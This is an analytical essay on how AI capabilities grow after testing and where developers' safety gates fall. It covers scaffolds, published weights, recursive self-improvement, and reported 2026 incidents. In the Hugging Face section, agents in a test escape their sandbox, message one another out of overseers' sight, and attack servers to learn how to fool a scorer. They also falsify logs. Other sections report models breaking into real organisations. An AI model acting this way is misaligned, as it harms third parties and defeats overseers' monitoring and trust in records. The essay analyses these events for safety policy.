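Longer runs help most where an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. That hints that longer runs would help less in laboratory biology, where results take days, but this is only a guess. Even in software, the evidence is mixed. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in one setup, the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed.

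Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones in AISI's tests. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An allowance that a developer bases on its last model may therefore be too small for its next one. Outsiders often cannot check the allowance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that 42 of 61 published test setups had no stated token limit, so a reader cannot tell whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

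### Better scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds: a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again; one that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater; and one in which the model writes a plan that a fresh session carries out. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

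Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable gained the most at the harder level, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the others, which may account for part of the gap.

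In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found almost no effect from replacing its own general-purpose scaffolds with these two products, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of resampled comparisons, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 per cent. Both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help although no user was present.

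Part of the disagreement may come from what scaffolds improve. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed tokens per solved task by up to a factor of 40. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex than in a rival scaffold at the default time limit, but that most of the gap closed when both had longer. A good scaffold may therefore mostly help a model work faster and use fewer tokens. If so, a developer that has already allowed for very long runs should not also add the full scaffold gain.

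Lower costs can still be dangerous. A scaffold that cuts the cost of an attempt fortyfold lets an attacker try 40 times for the same money, and an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success.

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, though. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 software repairs. All 30 failed on at least one task, and most of the agents failed on 23 tasks. The paper also proves that choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the ceiling of the best single agent sooner but can never exceed it. A majority vote can exceed it, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Running many copies therefore helps when failures are due to chance, but does little when every copy has the same weakness. The experiment did not include teams of models from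 different companies, which might share fewer weaknesses.

Letting one agent revise its own work also brought diminishing returns. Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 over three rounds of revision, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Part of that fall is an artefact, because tasks the agent had already solved could not improve further.

### One model, two scores on the same day

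GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the surrounding software. On the standard harness, or scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for the model, which keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

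| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness than its best in the first. At maximum effort, the second harness raised its score by about 3.7 points of log-odds. ARC-AGI-3 scores had been rising by roughly one point a month on that scale, so the change of software was worth about three and a half months of progress, although log-odds exaggerate differences close to 100 per cent. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

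Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW did in its launch coverage. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

For the release condition, the comparison shows that a test with a generic interface can leave e very large. It provides little evidence about g, because OpenAI had designed the better features before outsiders used the model. It also doesn't show that a better harness would make Astra similarly better at breaking into computers. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and mostly require remembering what worked, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

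*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether such gains carry over to other work. It describes a small change to the instructions of a general agent that uses Codex. The change raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 setups and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but had small, mixed effects on ordinary terminal tasks. The agent also used more tokens after the change, and the experiment could not show whether the better procedure or the extra computing produced the gains.

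ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an advanced harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. A person had to provide a place to run the code, but nobody had to design the tools, so some of g can come from the model itself during ordinary use.

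### Published weights and models that learn in use

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers), nobody can recall the copies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that when a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor its inputs and outputs, switch off risky features, limit how often people use it and withdraw access. None of this works on a downloaded copy.

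Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune its weights, and the experiments with deliberately hidden abilities showed how little fine-tuning it can take to bring an ability out. They can also use a stronger model to teach it. Davidson and colleagues describe a small model that learned from larger models' detailed explanations, and they estimate the gain at about tenfold for 2.5 per cent of the original training compute. This method cannot improve the best model, because no better teacher exists. But a released model gets better teachers whenever stronger models appear, so its ability can keep rising for years.

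Publishing weights is still a discrete step that a developer can decline to take. People also choose whether to take the later steps, but they need not test the result or hold it back. A law that targets large training runs will miss those steps too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules tied to the scale of pretraining, such as the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, would miss gains from reasoning at run time. He proposed that regulators also monitor other inputs, including the computing power used while models run.

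Models that keep learning while people use them challenge a different part of the optimists' argument, the assumption that an existing model does not become more capable by itself between training runs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen after release. Extra computing explores what the model and its scaffold can already do. Rewriting the scaffold may widen what they can do while the weights stay the same. Updating the weights during use can raise the limit of what the model can do. An inspector who checks only whether the weights have changed will miss a rewritten scaffold.

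A developer can turn continuous learning back into steps by collecting updates, applying them to a test copy and releasing the batch only if the copy passes. This gives up some of the benefit of learning in use, and it takes a lot of work if every customer's copy learns something different. Without such batches, the developer is in much the same position as the lake manager, watching a quantity drift. Unlike the lake manager, the developer can restore a saved copy from last week, which undoes the change in the model but not anything the model did in the meantime.

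### How large an allowance would a developer need?

Optimists can reply that a developer can leave a safety margin and keep testing, even without knowing exactly what outsiders will invent. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and triggering protections below the level of concern. In practice, that means setting a lower pass mark for the dangerous ability. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

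How long the allowance has to last matters as much as how fast outsiders improve the model. In the example with a danger threshold of 160 hours and tests that miss half a doubling, suppose outsiders add two doublings a year, which is also an invented number. For a hosted model, the allowance only has to cover the time until the next test and the time it takes to restrict access. For published weights, it has to last as long as people keep using the copies.

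| Form of release | Time the allowance must cover | g, in doublings | Highest measured level that is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a test every 3 months and a month to act | 4 months | 0.67 | 71 hours |
| Hosted, with a test every year and a month to act | 13 months | 2.17 | 25 hours |
| Weights published and in use for 2 years | 24 months | 4 | 7 hours |
| Weights published and in use for 3 years | 36 months | 6 | 1.8 hours |

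By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026. In this example, a model at that level reaches the threshold after 3.3 doublings of outside improvement, or about 20 months. A developer that expects people to use the weights for longer than that cannot safely publish such a model, so the allowance amounts to a ban on publishing anything near the frontier. The developer could still sell access to the model and test it frequently. Publishing the weights would also be safe if defenders repaired their systems faster than outsiders improved the model.

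The hosted rows assume that the developer retests on schedule, uses scaffolds as good as the best ones in use outside, and acts on the results. They also assume that nobody steals the weights, since a stolen copy belongs in the lower rows. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie new assessments largely to training events, such as a finished round of post-training or a jump in effective compute. A much better scaffold could therefore appear without prompting a new assessment.

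*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 25 per cent on how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The developer had said it might test more often, or move its alert level, if the pace of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. The assessors wanted to know which enhancements it had tried and how it had forecast later ones.

Two doublings a year forever is probably too pessimistic for a model whose weights stay fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, but cannot prove, that such a model has a ceiling that no scaffold can lift. If they are right, a developer could set g at the distance to that ceiling, regardless of the date. They propose an experiment, not yet run, that would help to find the ceiling. Researchers would give one unchanged model no tools, then the ability to run tests, then the ability to search code, and finally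 the ability to write and keep its own tools. At each stage they would count the tasks the model can solve at all within many attempts. If the count stays flat, these scaffolds only make the model faster, and the allowance for them can be small. If it rises at every stage, testing the model once with a fixed set of tools is not enough.

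## Can harm happen before the release decision?

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations during testing. In the most serious case, the trouble had started during training. The optimists treat the time before release as safe because people can test each model before it reaches the outside world. The allowance for what other people add to a model starts only at release.

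### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. The test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards on its public products to find out the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

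Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. From 11 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and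 obtained some private data. The agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes them trying to satisfy the imagined check.

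The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even so, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

The agents also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, which is the evidence people read after a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained altered entries. The investigators noticed only small trials but could not rule out larger alterations. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

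The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Who noticed, and when

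Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert because agents had also attacked the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

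People at OpenAI had seen earlier signs that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), were warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The people who led the July response did not grasp the significance |
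| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed a shared service and gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and repaired known flaws |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

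The behaviour had begun in training, before the July test. On 8 May, an agent that needed online files for a spreadsheet task tried to get around the block on internet access. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. OpenAI later found that serious cheating and serious unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In some cases the grading procedure had rewarded the behaviour and so strengthened it.

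The case for small steps relies on warnings coming before harm. Here the agents' behaviour was a visible warning more than six weeks before the harm, but OpenAI did not treat it as a reason to stop. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after using the incident to improve its monitors, so the system it had in early July might have done worse.

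### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the access.

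That review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. A search that large is reassuring, but Anthropic found the January incident only after about seven months and another company's disclosure.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. When researchers replayed parts of its run with stronger hints that the targets were real, it still took offensive actions and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

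Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. In a replica it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, as the replica was, so these rates may not carry over to real use.

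KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company after a configuration error in a test by Irregular, which had also built the environments in Anthropic's four incidents. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers. Google reported on 18 September, after a *Wall Street Journal* inquiry, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

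Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### Why a test can be riskier than a release

To find out the most a model can do, developers switch off its safeguards, give it a large budget and set it tasks at the edge of its ability. This reduces e, the ability that tests miss, but makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to take part in the message board, and that the instructions and software around its public products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

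In the worked example, the developer could train a successor to any model that measured below 57 hours. Suppose that switching off safeguards for a test halves the danger threshold T from 160 hours to 80, which is also an invented figure. The training line then falls to 28 hours, because the developer must test the next model without safeguards before it knows how capable that model is. If copies of the model can also pool their work, and this halves T again, the line falls to 14 hours. Wijk and colleagues thought the cooperating agents had achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it were very long-lived.

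A good sandbox raises T, because even a highly capable model can do little damage if it cannot reach anything. But a sandbox is software, and ExploitGym measures the ability to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. For this kind of ability, the sandbox has its own threshold, and a developer may discover where it is only when a model gets out.

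### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model may still use it. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its large increase in capabilities, and offered it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff were using the model heavily to write code, generate data and do other autonomous work.

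The update considers how such a model could do harm from inside the company by weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of these things. Anthropic had monitoring and security measures in place and saw no sign that the model was pursuing dangerous goals, so it judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for its previous models. It gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than previous jumps.

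*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic added before wider internal use of the model as an agent. The review is short compared with the 240 working hours that testers spent, with little success, looking for models that hid abilities. The paper also reports Anthropic's finding that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of Mythos Preview. If that is typical, the version that reaches a release gate behaves better than the earlier versions that staff used and tested. OpenAI's long-horizon model left its sandbox at the same stage, during limited use by staff.

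Mills (2026), in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (24 November), cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. Keeping future models for internal use is also under discussion.

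Mills names none of these sources and gives no measurements of the models' behavior, so readers cannot tell how widespread the view is among staff or how much worse the new models are than those already in use. The documented incidents make the fears plausible, because an unreleased model drove the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not confirm claims about later models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. That reply also applies to the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies.

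### What people can still undo

Optimists can point out that these incidents did little damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Each company changed its practices after learning of an incident, as developers are supposed to do after mild early failures.

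Amodei does not find this reassuring. He thinks a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers this forecast as his own judgment, without a calculation. But the outcome at Hugging Face did depend on the agents' goal, which happened to be getting information about a scorer.

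Developers can also reverse a training run that goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that in February the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed. So a gate can work in the middle of a run, and people can treat a long run as a series of shorter ones.

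Rolling back works only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. OpenAI staff learned how much serious cheating had increased during training only when they looked back after the attack.

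Rolling back a model also doesn't undo the changes it has made to other systems. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model, from the same family as Astra, found material that earlier agents had left on a shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' model would not have removed that material.

### Where the gates need to be

If harm can start during training, a developer needs to make decisions well before release. The earliest is whether to start a training run. KTVU reports that Anthropic made such a decision in November, when it chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The table shows later decisions and some of the company rules that now apply to them.

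| Stage | What people have to decide | Company rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training task enters a run | Whether the task rewards cheating | Anthropic required its teams to recertify every repaired task after the April freeze |
| During training | Whether to continue, stop or go back to a saved copy | OpenAI monitors written reasoning in all reinforcement learning with tools, for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level |
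| Before a cybersecurity test | Whether the sandbox is sealed and the tasks are solvable | Anthropic asks outside testers to check both, and to monitor runs as they happen |
| Before internal use | Whether staff may work with the model | Anthropic has its 24-hour review, and OpenAI has an alignment test that a model must pass |

OpenAI also expects responders to its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is the opposite of the advice on 27 June. The company is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

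These rules depend on the companies to follow them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company and examine its training processes and finished models, and he has committed Anthropic to this. The law only partly covers the early stages. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state summaries of their assessments. It does not require them to get permission before they start a training run or use a model internally. The legislation Amodei called for in November would let regulators block both.

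## Do people still set the steps when AI helps build its successor?

When AI models do part of the research behind better models, the system's state changes its own control parameter, as if the murk in a lake added to the lake's nutrients. People may still approve every training run, but the strength of this feedback loop depends on how much the models contribute to research, and approving a run does not change that.

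### A loop with strength k

Suppose researchers make one unit of progress, and that each unit makes the next generation of models good enough at research to produce k further units. The first unit leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. While k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, as the number of neutrons can in a lump of uranium.

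In practice, people keep contributing to each generation. If they add one unit of progress every time and k stays fixed, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times the pace people would manage alone. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 doubles the pace, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by a further five.

In the next table, progress starts at the steady pace for k = 0.5, and k then rises by 0.05 each generation. Each generation's progress is 1 (from people) plus k times the previous generation's progress.

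| Generation | k | Progress in that generation | Settled pace if k stopped rising there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 6.3 | No limit |
| 12 | 1.10 | 9.4 | No limit |
| 15 | 1.25 | 19.9 | No limit |
| 20 | 1.50 | 118 | No limit |

So a smooth rise in k takes the pace from 2 to about 6 in ten generations, and from 6 to 118 in the next ten. The pace grows by 17 per cent in the generation before k reaches the threshold of 1, 19 per cent in the generation when it does, and 21 per cent in the one after. Because nothing unusual happens at the threshold, a developer could cross it and notice only good progress.

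If k settled very close to 1, progress would look much the same for a long time whether k was just below 1 or just above it. Ten generations after a single push, total progress is 9.6 units at k = 0.99 and 10.5 at k = 1.01. After a hundred generations, the totals are 63 and 170.

The effect of each push also fades slowly near k = 1, much as a lake recovers slowly near its tipping point. Half of a push's total effect arrives within one generation at k = 0.5, seven at 0.9, and 69 at 0.99. In principle, a developer could estimate k from the correlation between progress in successive generations. But with only ten generations of data and a true k of 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.14, too large to rule out a value above 1.

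### What the companies measure

One measure of AI's role in building its successor is how much of the research the models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it by the end of that year. A few months of one company's models rating themselves is weak evidence for that forecast.

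OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher is March 2028.

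However, the share of work a model leads is not k. A model might lead a quarter of the tasks because those are the easy ones, or lead none and still double everyone's output as an assistant.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model in October estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

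Code output is easier to count, but it has to be converted into research. A July analysis by METR (2026) starts from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produce. It treats research as a mixture of coding and other work, with researchers free to shift time between the two. If the two kinds of work substitute for each other to a middling degree (an elasticity of 1), METR's formula reduces to

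research uplift = 8^β

where β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. For someone who used to code half the time, eight times the code comes to about 2.8 times the research. At a quarter of the time it comes to 1.7. Those shares are illustrative, and the formula gives an extra line of code the same worth as an old one.

### METR's finding at Anthropic

METR researchers spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, trying to measure directly how fast its models were improving. They had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data, computing figures and about 15 members of staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up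 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison.

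In the simple model, a settled pace of twice the human one corresponds to k = 0.5. If AI accounts for only 80 per cent of the extra speed, k falls to 0.44. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the human pace gives a k between 0.23 and 0.67. The comparison is rough because the earlier period already included some help from AI, so the true k is probably somewhat higher, and because a loop that is still strengthening has not settled at any pace.

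Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted the criticism but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His argument may be sound, but the people best placed to judge whether the loop is near its threshold are still those running it and a few invited outsiders.

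The uncertainty already matters for a gate. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less confidence, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether a company is above or below 2.

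### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight colleagues tried to calculate the strength of the loop from published data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Below a loop strength of 1, growth then slows and fizzles out. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Their loop strength, which plays the part of k, is a product of three factors:

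- Research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so effort translates into better methods at a rate of about 1.
- A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
- Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some fraction u.

The product, k, is 6.5u, which passes 1 when u is about 15 per cent. To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported for Claude Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a u of 9 per cent a point and a k of about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

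The estimate of k could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold uplift would halve k to about 0.3. But they also list a 2026 estimate that training methods improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Replacing the threefold figure with that one and keeping everything else the same doubles k to about 1.2, which is over the threshold. The recent slope may also be steeper than the average since early 2025. If staff uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the October model, as the polls suggest, and those models were fewer than five index points apart, the recent u would be above 15 per cent.

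Even a loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it free cuts the total by a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress speeds up on whatever AI can optimise and then stalls on what it cannot. Some new methods may also help only with more training compute, so further progress would depend on people buying, powering and housing more chips. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

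METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it learned more and is not confident. Bottlenecks are also less reassuring if the dangerous abilities improve first. AI's software skills are likely to improve quickly because software is easy to check, and attacks on software are among the dangers that developers worry about most.

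The threshold at k = 1 does not depend on whether people remain involved. Amodei reserves the term full recursive self-improvement for a model that builds its successor without human involvement, and thinks today's models cannot do this yet. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Such assistance can push k past 1 even if a person approves every step, while k can stay below 1 under full automation if new ideas become hard enough to find.

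### A wait between generations

Amodei proposes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. He compares the proposal to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and exempts safety research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that the company may lengthen the wait and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once.

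When each generation of a model helps build the next, a wait limits how many generations can fit in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The time needed to build each model lowers the limit further. The last column shows how long the run in the earlier table would take to get from k = 0.5 to k = 1.

| Wait | Most generations a year, if building takes no time | Most generations a year, if building takes 30 days | Time for ten generations, with 30 days' building |
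|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 12 | 10 months |
| 14 days | 26 | 8 | 14 months |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 | 30 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 | 39 months |

A thirty-day interval between models is roughly realistic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. At that rate, the 14-day wait slows the loop a little, and the proposed legal wait would slow it a lot.

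A waiting period need not reduce the number of models a company builds. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build another, and building took 30 days, a company could still finish a model every month by running three overlapping chains, each using the latest model that had completed its wait. But an improvement in one model would take 90 days to reach a model it had helped to build.

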